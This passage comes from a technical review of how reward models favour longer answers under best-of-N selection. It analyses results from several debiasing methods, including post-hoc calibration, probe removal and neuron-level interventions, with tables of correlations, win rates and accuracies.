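Favoring long answers is a bias if the wider spread in their scores comes from reward-model error. If long answers really vary more in quality, the best answer will usually be a long one, and selection is right to choose it. Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, that the reward model scores short answers without error, and that its errors on long answers account for the rest of their spread. The highest-scoring of the 32 long answers scores about 4.1 points on average, but three-quarters of the variance in long answers'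 scores is error, so its expected quality is about 1.0. The best short answer would have an expected quality of about 2.1, so selection gains about half as much quality as it would by ignoring the long answers.

The procedure for fitting the curve gives little protection, because it reduces the weight of answers that score far above or below the curve. The answers far above it, which best-of-N selection is most likely to pick, therefore have the least influence on the correction.

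This remains a possibility because the published tests of post-hoc calibration report correlations, accuracies and win rates, none of which shows whether corrected scores vary more among long answers or among short ones. Landesberg mentions uneven noise as one reason selection might perform worse than a simple model predicts, but does not separate it from other causes such as ties. Unequal spread also cannot by itself explain the within-prompt correlations that Lamparth and colleagues found after calibration, because it leaves the correlation at zero. Unequal spread could add to the effect of pooling or work against it.

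### Candidates from a different source

A developer may fit the correction on one set of answers and apply it to answers from another language model or to another kind of prompt. This is harmless if the score is an exact weighted sum of length and the other measured traits. Lamparth and colleagues show that a least-squares fit then recovers the same weights from any set of answers in which the traits vary independently enough to tell apart. If the score is non-linear, the fitted weights depend on which answers were used for the fit.

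Suppose that length contributes 0.6ℓ − 0.1ℓ² points to the score, with ℓ in hundreds of words, so that the contribution rises up to 300 words and then falls. If lengths are spread symmetrically around an average m, the least-squares slope is 0.6 − 0.2m. Audit answers that average 200 words have a slope of 0.2, so the correction deducts 0.2 points per hundred words. Candidates that average 400 words already have a slope of −0.2, and the deduction takes it to −0.4. The correction doubles the penalty for length among these candidates, even though it brought the slope to zero on the audit answers and the reward model has not changed. In a similar model with a squared length term, Lamparth and colleagues show that changing only the average length of the audit answers can change the type of outcome the correction produces.

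Post-hoc calibration is less prone to this problem than a straight-line correction, because its curve can follow the bend as long as the audit answers cover the candidates' lengths. But the curve depends only on length, so it can't account for anything else that changes how length affects the score. If a reward model rewards length in explanations but penalises it in maths solutions, a curve fitted on explanations will be wrong for maths at every length.

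There is some evidence of such differences. Fein and colleagues found that four newer reward models penalised verbose maths solutions but gave higher scores to longer answers on a mixed benchmark, though the longer answers on that benchmark may have been better. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed deduction per character worked less well on AlpacaEval than on RewardBench. They suggest this was because the answers being compared differed more in length on AlpacaEval. The difference was below 600 characters for 60% of the RewardBench pairs but for less than 40% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, so the same deduction changed the relative scores more on AlpacaEval.

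Neither result shows a change in the source of the answers bringing back a bias that post-hoc calibration had removed. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by fitting a new curve to each batch of answers they correct. In the test by Lamparth and colleagues, only the individual prompts differed between fitting and selection, so a change of source can have contributed little to the length dependence they found. A change of source is a more serious risk in reinforcement learning, where the language model that writes the answers changes throughout training while a correction fitted at the start stays the same.

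### How the effect grows with N

Any dependence on length that remains within prompts has a larger effect when there are more candidates. Suppose that the scores and lengths of the answers to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that σ is the standard deviation of length. We can write the length of an answer as

ℓ = average length + ρ · σ · z + remainder

Here z is the score in standard deviations above the average, and the remainder is independent of the score. Selection picks the answer with the highest z and has no effect on the average remainder. The expected difference between the length of the selected answer and the average length is therefore

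ρ · σ · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal numbers.

The table applies this to the pooling example, in which the correction changed the within-prompt slope from 0.1 to −0.15. If the standard deviation among answers to a prompt is 200 words for length and about 2 points for score, these slopes correspond to correlations of about 0.10 and −0.15. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

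| N | m(N) | Length shift before correction (words) | Length shift after correction (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | +21 | −31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +35 | −53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | +47 | −70 |
| 256 | 2.83 | +57 | −85 |

A correlation of −0.15, which would be hard to notice in a scatter plot, makes the selected answer 70 words shorter than average when N is 64. The shift grows more slowly as N increases, because each fourfold increase in N adds less to m(N) than the one before. Most of the shift at N = 256 is already present at N = 16.

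The same calculation applies to quality. The expected gain in quality from selection is ρ · σ · m(N), where ρ is the within-prompt correlation between score and true quality, and σ is the standard deviation of quality. The best possible gain is σ · m(N), so selection captures a share ρ of it. Landesberg derives this result and uses it as a baseline. With ρ = 0.27, the judge should have captured 27% of the possible gain, but it captured 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from the model.

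Under joint normality, the length shift and the quality gain both grow in proportion to m(N), so their ratio is the same at every N. A larger N makes the selected answers shorter or longer, but it also makes them better, provided that the reward model's scores correlate positively with quality within prompts. Quality can stop rising or start falling as N increases only if the relationship between score and quality is different among the highest scores than among the rest, which joint normality rules out.

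The formula is only a rough guide to real data. Landesberg reports nearly the same within-prompt correlation between judge and reference on two datasets, 0.63 on RewardBench 2 and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers. Yet selection captured 86.7% of the possible gain on RewardBench 2, with four answers per prompt, and 49.5% on HelpSteer2, with two. Answer lengths are also usually skewed, and the selected answer's length can't fall outside the range of the candidates' lengths. The growth of the length effect with N is still a prediction for corrected reward models, because Lamparth and colleagues ran their test only at N = 64.

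## How often the bias came back in a test of five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration on five reward models and two sets of prompts, with 64 candidate answers per prompt. In seven of the ten combinations of model and prompt set, the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt was stronger after the correction than before. Two of the three exceptions involved the oldest and weakest reward model. The selected answers changed little in quality and sometimes improved.

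### How the test worked

Fein and colleagues used the same five reward models in their experiment with concise and verbose maths solutions. The three Skywork models share a training procedure but start from different language models. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper. DeBERTa is far weaker than the rest. It picks the best answer on RewardBench 2 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, while the other models score between 69.8% and 89.4%.

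Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, answered the open-ended instructions in AlpacaEval and the maths problems in GSM8K. Lamparth and colleagues fitted the calibration curves on 293 AlpacaEval prompts (18,752 answers) and tested them on the other 512. For GSM8K, they fitted the curves on the first 512 questions (32,768 answers) and tested them on the remaining 807.

For every reward model, they used Huang and colleagues' main settings (a bandwidth of 1/3 and a strength γ of 1) without tuning them. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they fitted each curve on one set of prompts and applied it to another. This made little difference on AlpacaEval, where the average pooled correlation on the new prompts still fell from 0.316 to 0.037. They do not give a pooled correlation for GSM8K, so it is unclear how fully the correction removed the pooled correlation there.

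The test measured the within-prompt correlation for each reward model and the quality of the selected answers, but not the length of those answers, which would have been the most direct evidence of a bias in selection.

### Length dependence before and after

The table gives the within-prompt correlations between score and length. The last two rows average the absolute values of these correlations, so preferences for long and short answers do not cancel out.

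| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, calibrated | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |
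| Average size, all five | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.096 |
| Average size, without DeBERTa | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.020 | 0.117 |

Across all five models, the average size of the bias rose only slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. These changes are small enough that a different choice of reward models could easily have reversed them. The averages rose so little because calibration greatly reduced DeBERTa's preference for long answers, which offset much of the increase in the other four models. Without DeBERTa, the average size rose by about half on AlpacaEval and almost sixfold on GSM8K.

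The original AlpacaEval scores had an average pooled correlation of 0.316, about three times the average within-prompt correlation. Much of the trend that the curve removed therefore probably came from differences between prompts, which don't affect best-of-N selection. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have greatly overestimated the problem and applied too large a correction.

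Lamparth and colleagues do not report the pooled correlation for each model, but if five absolute values average 0.037, none can exceed 5 × 0.037 = 0.185. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a within-prompt correlation of −0.228, so its scores correlated more strongly with length within prompts than across the pooled answers.

The correlations come without confidence intervals, but a rough calculation indicates how precise they are. If score and length were unrelated, the correlation among 64 answers would still vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 1/√63, or 0.13. Real prompts also differ from one another, so the calculation assumes a larger standard deviation of 0.3. The average over 512 prompts then has a standard error of 0.3/√512, or about 0.013, and a 95% interval of roughly ±0.026. For the 807 GSM8K questions, the interval is about ±0.021.

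By this estimate, the original GSM8K correlations of the four newer models are barely distinguishable from zero, if at all. The changes after calibration are larger than the margin of error in every row of the table. The smallest is AllenAI-Llama-8B's change from −0.061 to −0.099 on AlpacaEval. The margin of error covers only the choice of prompts, so answers from another language model could give different correlations.

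### In what sense the bias came back

On AlpacaEval, none of the four newer reward models regained a preference for long answers. Three switched from preferring long answers to preferring short ones. The new preference was about half as strong as the old one in Skywork-Llama-8B, about twice as strong in Skywork-Qwen-8B, and more than two and a half times as strong in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Among answers to the same prompt, AllenAI-Llama-8B already preferred short ones, and the correction strengthened that preference. Only DeBERTa responded as intended, keeping less than a third of its original preference for long answers.

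On GSM8K, the four newer models showed almost no within-prompt correlation before the correction. The correction gave all four a preference for long solutions, so it created a length dependence rather than restoring one. The correlations fell on AlpacaEval and rose on GSM8K, as expected if the pooled trend was upward on AlpacaEval and downward on GSM8K.

The phrase "three of four" in earlier accounts of the experiment could refer to either of two sets of models. In the abstract on the page of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where they presented the work, Lamparth and colleagues write that calibration "reintroduces bias under best-of-N selection on three of four SOTA reward models". SOTA (state-of-the-art) refers to the four newer models. The bias reversed sign on AlpacaEval in three of them and ended further from zero in three, but it did both only in the two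 Skywork-Qwen models.

An earlier version of the full paper stated that, for the three models whose correlations became negative, the new correlations were also larger in size than the originals. That is wrong for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose correlation went from 0.134 to −0.065. The earlier version also said the GSM8K results showed the same pattern, but did not list the correlations by model. The latest version lists them and reports that the sign was the opposite of the one on AlpacaEval. It also separates models whose correlations changed sign from those whose correlations ended further from zero. The correction makes the result less tidy but somewhat stronger, because the correlations for all four newer models moved away from zero on GSM8K.

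The correlations are small, and even the largest, −0.228, corresponds to only about 5% of the variance in scores within a prompt. But best-of-64 selection magnifies their effect. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, a rough estimate is that the answer Skywork-Qwen-0.6B selects on AlpacaEval would have been about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average with the original scores and 0.5 shorter with the calibrated ones. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same method gives a change from 0.3 longer to 0.15 shorter.

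### Effect on the quality of the selected answers

A change in length matters mainly if it makes the selected answers worse. For AlpacaEval, Lamparth and colleagues report the length-controlled win rate of answers selected with the calibrated scores against those selected with the original scores, where 50% means no difference. For GSM8K, they report the percentage of selected solutions that were correct.

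| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, calibrated against original (%) | GSM8K accuracy, original (%) | GSM8K accuracy, calibrated (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.43 | 32.8 | 32.3 | −0.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.65 | 71.5 | 67.9 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.07 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.24 | 71.9 | 71.3 | −0.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.19 | 65.8 | 66.2 | +0.4 |
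| Average | 49.7 | 62.1 | 61.2 | −0.9 |

On AlpacaEval, calibration made selection worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B and better for DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. All five models' win rates are within 2 points of 50%. Fein and colleagues report the same win rates and mark these four differences as statistically significant.

Some results may be wrongly marked as significant. For 50.43% to differ significantly from 50%, the standard error must be no more than about 0.2 percentage points. If each of the 512 prompts gave a simple win or loss, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. Ties, such as prompts where both sets of scores select the same answer, reduce it. But ties alone could reduce it to 0.2 only if the two selections differed on about one prompt in a hundred, which is unlikely given how much the correlations changed.

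A more plausible reason is that the length-controlled win rate averages the predictions of a fitted statistical model, which vary less than the judge's individual verdicts. A standard error based on those predictions may leave out some of the uncertainty. Fein and colleagues took their standard errors from the AlpacaEval software and did not print them, so readers cannot check this from the tables. If the true standard error is nearer 2 points, none of the five win rates is clearly different from 50%.

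Fein and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval estimates the length adjustment in this win rate across all prompts together, so the adjustment may not suit the answers to a particular prompt. They object to post-hoc calibration for a similar reason. Lamparth and colleagues add that a corrected reward model might lose the comparison just because it selects answers of a different length. They therefore judge the two losing models by the within-prompt correlations as much as by the win rates.

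GSM8K avoids these difficulties because a solution is either right or wrong. The clearest harm in the test is AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss of 3.6 points, or about 29 of the 807 questions. This net loss would be statistically significant at the 5% level if calibration changed the outcome, in either direction, on fewer than about 220 questions. The published results do not show how many outcomes changed. The number is likely to be below 220, because solutions were chosen from the same 64 with and without calibration, and calibration altered the scores only according to length.

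For the other four models, the change was at most 5 questions in either direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B therefore accounts for most of the fall in average accuracy. It is also the only model that did noticeably worse on both sets of prompts.

The length correlation that remained after calibration is a poor guide to which models lost quality. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B acquired the strongest preference for short answers on AlpacaEval, yet it had the highest win rate. Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation on GSM8K rose from 0.022 to 0.112 with no change in accuracy. Calibration removed nearly all of DeBERTa's large preference for long GSM8K solutions, but its accuracy fell by half a point. With only five reward models, though, a relationship could easily go unnoticed.

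Lamparth and colleagues say the two AlpacaEval losses could be either overcorrection or harmful bias substitution. They cannot tell which because in this experiment they did not measure other traits of the selected answers, such as confidence and flattery. They also acknowledge that the classification depends on how large a change must be to count as a loss, and that a stricter threshold would change it for several of the models.

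### Whether zero is the right target

If the longer answers to a prompt are usually more complete, a reward model whose scores have zero correlation with length undervalues them. The comparison so far doesn't account for this, since it treats a correlation closer to zero as better.

Fein and colleagues accept this. Their stated aim is for length to make no difference to the score when correctness is the same, which still allows a positive correlation overall. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues define a trait as spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other measured traits are known. They note that length may not meet this condition.

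The objection affects the two sets of prompts differently. Assume that the right correlation between length and score is the same for every reward model. On AlpacaEval, calibration lowered all the correlations, so it moved a model closer to the right value only if that value is below the midpoint between the model's old and new correlations. The midpoints are +0.11 for DeBERTa, +0.03 for Skywork-Llama-8B, −0.04 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, −0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and −0.08 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. If longer answers deserve somewhat higher scores and the right value is, for example, +0.05, calibration made all four newer models worse. It improved all four only if the shorter answers to a prompt tend to be better.

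On GSM8K, the objection can favour calibration, because the correction raised the correlations of the newer models. Their midpoints lie between +0.03 and +0.09. If longer solutions to the same problem were more often correct, and the right value was above +0.09, calibration would have improved all four. The accuracy results give little support to this reading, since one model lost 3.6 points and none gained more than 0.4. Correlating length with correctness among the 64 solutions to each problem would test it directly. Lamparth and colleagues had the data but do not report this correlation.

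A correlation near zero also doesn't show that a reward model has no length bias. Before calibration, AllenAI-Llama-8B had a within-prompt correlation of only +0.030 on GSM8K. Yet in the earlier experiment by Fein and colleagues, its accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct solution was verbose instead of concise. Rewriting the solutions may have changed their length far more than sampling from one language model usually does. If longer samples tend to be better in other ways, that could also offset a real penalty for length.

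The within-prompt correlation is useful mainly for showing that the correction did not do what the pooled figure implied, which holds whatever the right correlation is. Judging whether the new dependence is worse than the old one requires knowing the right correlation, and that takes a measure of quality.

### What the choice of strength could explain

Huang and colleagues let users adjust γ, and a weaker correction might have avoided the reversals. Lamparth and colleagues did not try other values, but their results allow a rough estimate of the effect. Subtracting γ times a fixed curve changes the covariance between score and length in exact proportion to γ. The correlation also changes nearly in proportion if the spread of the scores stays about the same.

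On that assumption, the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval would reach zero at a strength of about 0.3 for the two Skywork-Qwen models, 0.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 1.4 for DeBERTa. No positive strength would bring AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation to zero, because it started out negative and the correction lowers it further. On GSM8K, the best strength would be about 1.05 for DeBERTa and about 0.2 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, while the other three models would do best with almost no correction or none.

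A weaker correction would therefore have helped some of the models, but no single strength suits all of them. Even for the same model, the best strength differs between the two sets of prompts. To find it, a developer would have to measure the within-prompt correlation or the quality of the selected answers, because using the pooled correlation would give a strength of about 1 in every case.

Trying several strengths would also help explain the losses in quality. If some strength between 0 and 1 improved on the original scores, the loss at full strength would come from removing too much. If none did, the curve had probably removed something the reward model had correctly rewarded. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this test for debiasing methods in general but state that they did not run it here.

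### How far the result extends

Fein et al. and Lamparth et al. report the same correlations, win rates and accuracies for post-hoc calibration, so the two papers amount to one experiment. Their shared authors include the two who led the development of a competing debiasing method, which did better than calibration on most of the same comparisons, so the authors had an interest in the outcome. But they followed the published settings, reported the cases in which calibration improved selection, and released their code, which makes the result easier to check.

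The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, but it somewhat favoured the paper's own method, because that method was fitted on long and short answers to the same prompt. GSM8K accuracy is a more neutral measure, and by that measure calibration clearly harmed only one reward model.

The experiment tested only one version of one correction for one trait. Lamparth and colleagues did not test the within-prompt correction that they describe elsewhere in the paper. Running it on the same answers would show how much of the remaining length dependence comes from pooling. They also took every candidate from a single language model with about a billion parameters. Answers from a larger model could differ in how much their lengths vary and in how length relates to quality.

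The five reward models are also less varied than they might appear. Three share a training procedure, and the developers of the four newer models had all curated their training data to reduce length bias. The fifth, DeBERTa, had no such treatment, and it is the only model in which calibration reduced the preference for longer answers to the same prompt without reversing it. This is consistent with the training gains that Huang and colleagues obtained with two strongly biased reward models. Post-hoc calibration may therefore still help a reward model that strongly prefers longer answers to the same prompt, but this test included only one such model, which is too few to establish that.

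## Other debiasing methods tested under best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection does not always bring a length bias back. In the same test of five reward models, Fein and colleagues also tested a method that edits a reward model's internal activations. On both sets of prompts, scores for answers to the same prompt depended less on length after the edit than before. Other researchers have edited the reward model's last layer, retrained the whole model, switched off some of its neurons or changed the selection rule. Two of these methods made the selected answers shorter without any clear loss of quality. None of these researchers measured the correlation between score and length within a prompt, so their results are hard to compare with those for post-hoc calibration.

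### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer combines them into a score. Probe removal, the method of Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in which the activations move when an answer gets longer and deletes it. If h stands for the activations of an answer, the procedure is:

1. Collect long and short answers to the same prompts.
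2. Average h over the long answers and over the short ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the probe p.
3. For each new answer, replace h with h − (p·h)p, which has no component along p.
4. Let the last layer calculate the score from the new activations.

If the last layer is linear, so that the score is r = w·h + b for some weights w, the corrected score is

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h)

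Post-hoc calibration deducts the same amount from any two answers of equal length. Here the deduction depends on p·h, so two 300-word answers can lose different amounts if only one has the activations typical of a long answer.

The probe also avoids the pooling problem. Each prompt has equal numbers of long and short answers, so anything the prompt adds to the activations of all its answers cancels in the difference between the two groups. After the correction, the average score gap between the long and short answers used for fitting is exactly zero. Like post-hoc calibration, probe removal therefore passes a check on its own fitting data by construction, but the gap it removes is between answers to the same prompt.

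For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues fitted the probe on the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each of the 293 fitting prompts, or 1,172 of the 18,752 answers used for post-hoc calibration. For GSM8K, they fitted new probes on the first 512 questions. The table gives the within-prompt correlation between score and length before and after probe removal, the length-controlled win rate against answers selected with the original scores, and the accuracy of the selected maths solutions.

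| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | GSM8K correlation | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.005 | +0.297 → −0.005 | 54.42 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | +0.030 → +0.001 | 46.23 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → +0.087 | +0.022 → −0.007 | 51.48 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → +0.032 | −0.005 → −0.008 | 51.69 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
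| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → +0.041 | −0.024 → −0.013 | 51.76 | 65.8 → 65.7 |

The average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, every model's correlation moved towards zero without changing sign. The correction was incomplete for the three Skywork models, which kept about half to two-thirds of their preference for long answers.

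On GSM8K, the four newer models had almost no length dependence to remove, and most of the fall in the average comes from DeBERTa. Probe removal did not create a dependence in the newer models, whereas post-hoc calibration created one in all four. Fein and colleagues write that the correlation moved towards zero in all five models, but their table shows it moving slightly away from zero in Skywork-Qwen-8B, from −0.005 to −0.008, a difference too small to matter.

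Quality improved only slightly. Average GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain, since the average for the other four models stayed at 69.4%. DeBERTa had the strongest bias and was the worst at judging maths, so it had the most room to improve.

The win rate on AlpacaEval rose above 50% for four of the five models. AllenAI-Llama-8B had a win rate of 46.23%, lower than its 48.65% with post-hoc calibration, even though its within-prompt correlation had moved almost to zero. A reward model can therefore become less dependent on length and still select worse answers. This may be because the longest of 64 answers also tend to be more complete than the shortest. The probe would then include some of that difference, and deleting it would remove information the reward model was using correctly.

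Incomplete removal is a less likely reason. Fein and colleagues separately trained linear classifiers to tell verbose maths solutions from concise ones by their activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier for AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 0.996. After they removed a single direction, a new classifier scored 0.509. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the score fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that model stores information about length in more than one direction.

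The effect of probe removal also depends on the prompts used to fit the probe. For most of their other experiments, Fein and colleagues used a probe fitted on concise and verbose maths solutions. On the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2, this probe cut the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.611 to 0.067. It raised the correlation for the other four models, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, as expected for models that penalise verbose maths solutions. But on AlpacaEval the three Skywork models preferred long answers, so the correction had to work in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues therefore fitted new probes there and did not test the maths probe under selection. Developers who use the method will probably need to refit the probe for each kind of prompt.

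The test used only N = 64 and one small language model. Fein and colleagues did not report the length of the selected answers or measure whether other traits, such as confidence, had changed.

### Editing the reward head

With a linear last layer, often called the reward head, deleting p from the activations gives the same scores as keeping the activations and changing the weights from w to w − (w·p)p. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the weights directly:

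w′ = w − λ · [(w·C)/(C·C)] · C

If λ is 1 and C points along p, this is probe removal. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and choose the strength.

To find C, Liu and colleagues train a small network to detect seven traits from the activations: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing without good reason). The training data are 53,678 preference pairs, plus answers rewritten to increase or decrease most of the traits. C is the covariance between the activations and the network's output for one trait, calculated over individual answers to many prompts. At λ = 1, the edited score has zero covariance with that output on those answers.

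Liu and colleagues tune the edit strength λ for each trait instead of fixing it at 1. They try 12 values from 0.125 to 2 and keep the one that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on 13,172 other preference pairs by no more than 2 points. Post-hoc calibration has no such limit because it doesn't use preference labels. For a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the traits by their influence on the scores. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and another, BiasReducer-M, combines up to four.

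Of the tests described here, only the selection test varies N. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B chose among 16, 64 or 256 answers. The original and edited versions of the reward model scored the same answers. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated each selected answer's quality from 1 to 10 and separately judged whether it was unnecessarily verbose. The table shows the results for BiasReducer-M.

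| Language model | N | Words, original | Words, edited | Verbose, original (%) | Verbose, edited (%) | Quality, original | Quality, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 | 221 | 65 | 55 | 4.84 | 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 253 | 220 | 64 | 55 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 | 228 | 65 | 59 | 4.96 | 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 263 | 225 | 70 | 57 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 263 | 218 | 72 | 57 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
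| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 267 | 225 | 74 | 62 | 4.43 | 4.49 |

The edited reward model selected shorter answers than the original at every N, and their quality was the same or slightly better. As N rose from 16 to 256, the answers selected from Qwen3-4B became 19 words longer with the original model but only 7 words longer with the edited one. With the edited model, the answers selected from Llama-3.2-3B did not become longer. Measured by word count, the bias did not come back as N increased.

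The gap between the two versions is a rough test of how the length effect grows with N. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, the gap should grow in proportion to m(N), so it should be 1.6 times as large at N = 256 as at N = 16. For Qwen3-4B, the gap grew from 25 to 37 words, close to the 40 that the formula predicts. For Llama-3.2-3B, it grew from 38 to only 42 words, compared with a predicted 61. So the effect of an edit may level off sooner than the formula predicts.

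The verbosity ratings are less reassuring, because the share of edited selections judged verbose rose by 4 to 5 percentage points between N = 64 and N = 256 for both language models. This could be an early sign that the preference for verbose answers returns under stronger selection, or it could be chance. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, but if they used 100 prompts, as they did when evaluating their training experiment, each share would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

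RM-Mistral-7B was also the most favourable choice of reward model. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, Arena-StyleConflict, from 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. RM-Mistral-7B scored the shorter answer higher in only 20.3% of pairs, the lowest figure among the study's five reward models. BiasReducer-M raised this to 56.1%, the largest gain of the five. The selection results therefore apply to a reward model with a strong bias towards long answers. It is unknown whether the method is safe for a reward model with little bias, where post-hoc calibration caused most of its harm.

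Liu and colleagues also used the original and edited reward models in reinforcement learning, which is a harder test because the answers change during training. After 80 rounds with the original reward model, the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers had grown from 274 words to 331. With the edited model, it grew only to 285 words, and the answers were rated higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29). Llama-3.2-3B's final answers averaged 318 words with the original model and 291 with the edited one, with almost equal quality.

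The study does not report the average length of the candidates, so although the edit made the selected answers shorter, it is unclear whether the edited reward model now favours short answers. The judge also checked for unsupported confidence, but the published tables do not include those results.

### Learning the length curve during training

Both methods above correct a finished reward model. Zhao and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into training with a method called FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model on 30,000 comparisons from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They then train a small second network that takes only an answer's length and outputs a number, so that its outputs correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. This produces a curve of score against length. In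 the last stage, they train the reward model to predict the recorded preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve can follow the bias as it changes.

The learned curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. Deducting a fixed amount per token would therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

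For the selection test, Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and used each to choose the best of eight answers. They compared FiMi-RM with an uncorrected reward model, a fixed length penalty and ODIN, a 2024 method that trains separate outputs for length and quality. They used GPT-4 to compare the selected answers with the language model's ordinary ones.

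| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, length-controlled win rate (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, characters | Gemma2-9B, length-controlled win rate (%) | Gemma2-9B, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.25 | 638 | 62.91 | 756 |
| Length penalty | 69.22 | 620 | 62.69 | 712 |
| ODIN | 71.38 | 512 | 63.46 | 684 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.59 | 543 | 66.68 | 534 |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in both cases, but with Qwen2.5-7B it led ODIN by only 1.2 points, and ODIN selected shorter answers on average. Zhao and colleagues also compared the full length distributions and found that ODIN mostly moved selection from long answers to medium ones, while FiMi-RM chose more short ones. Without the candidates' average length, it is again unclear whether this reflects a neutral reward model or a mild preference for short answers.

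FiMi-RM's training computes the correlation across all the answers in a batch, so it mixes prompts, as post-hoc calibration does. But the reward model is also trained to predict which of two answers to the same prompt people preferred. If removing the pooled trend creates a harmful preference within prompts, these predictions get worse, and training counteracts that preference. This may protect FiMi-RM from overcorrection, though Zhao and colleagues did not measure the within-prompt correlation that would confirm it.

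Selecting from eight candidates is also a mild test, because under joint normality the length shift at N = 8 is about 61% of the shift at N = 64. Zhao and colleagues did not test larger values of N, measure other traits of the selected answers or include post-hoc calibration in the comparison.

### Intervening on individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, propose a narrower edit called CIRM. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with any of five traits: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap with the words of the prompt. They then fix each of these neurons at its median value. The edit affected 1.7% of neurons in one reward model, GRM, and fewer than 0.1% in the other, FsfairX.

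Shinoda and colleagues did not run a strict best-of-N test of CIRM, but followed the training experiment of Huang and colleagues, in which the reward model picks the best and worst of five answers to each prompt as training data. They did not judge the quality of the picked answers, but they reported how often the highest-scoring answer was longer than the lowest-scoring one, which directly measures length preference within prompts.

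They also ran post-hoc calibration on both reward models, so the study is an independent check on that method. The table includes results from RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones written in different styles. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs the incorrect one does. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on both.

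| Reward model | Correction | Easy pairs correct (%) | Hard pairs correct (%) | Highest-scoring answer is the longer one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 63.2 |
| FsfairX | Post-hoc calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 41.7 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 63.4 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 54.9 |
| GRM | Post-hoc calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 52.7 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 51.7 |

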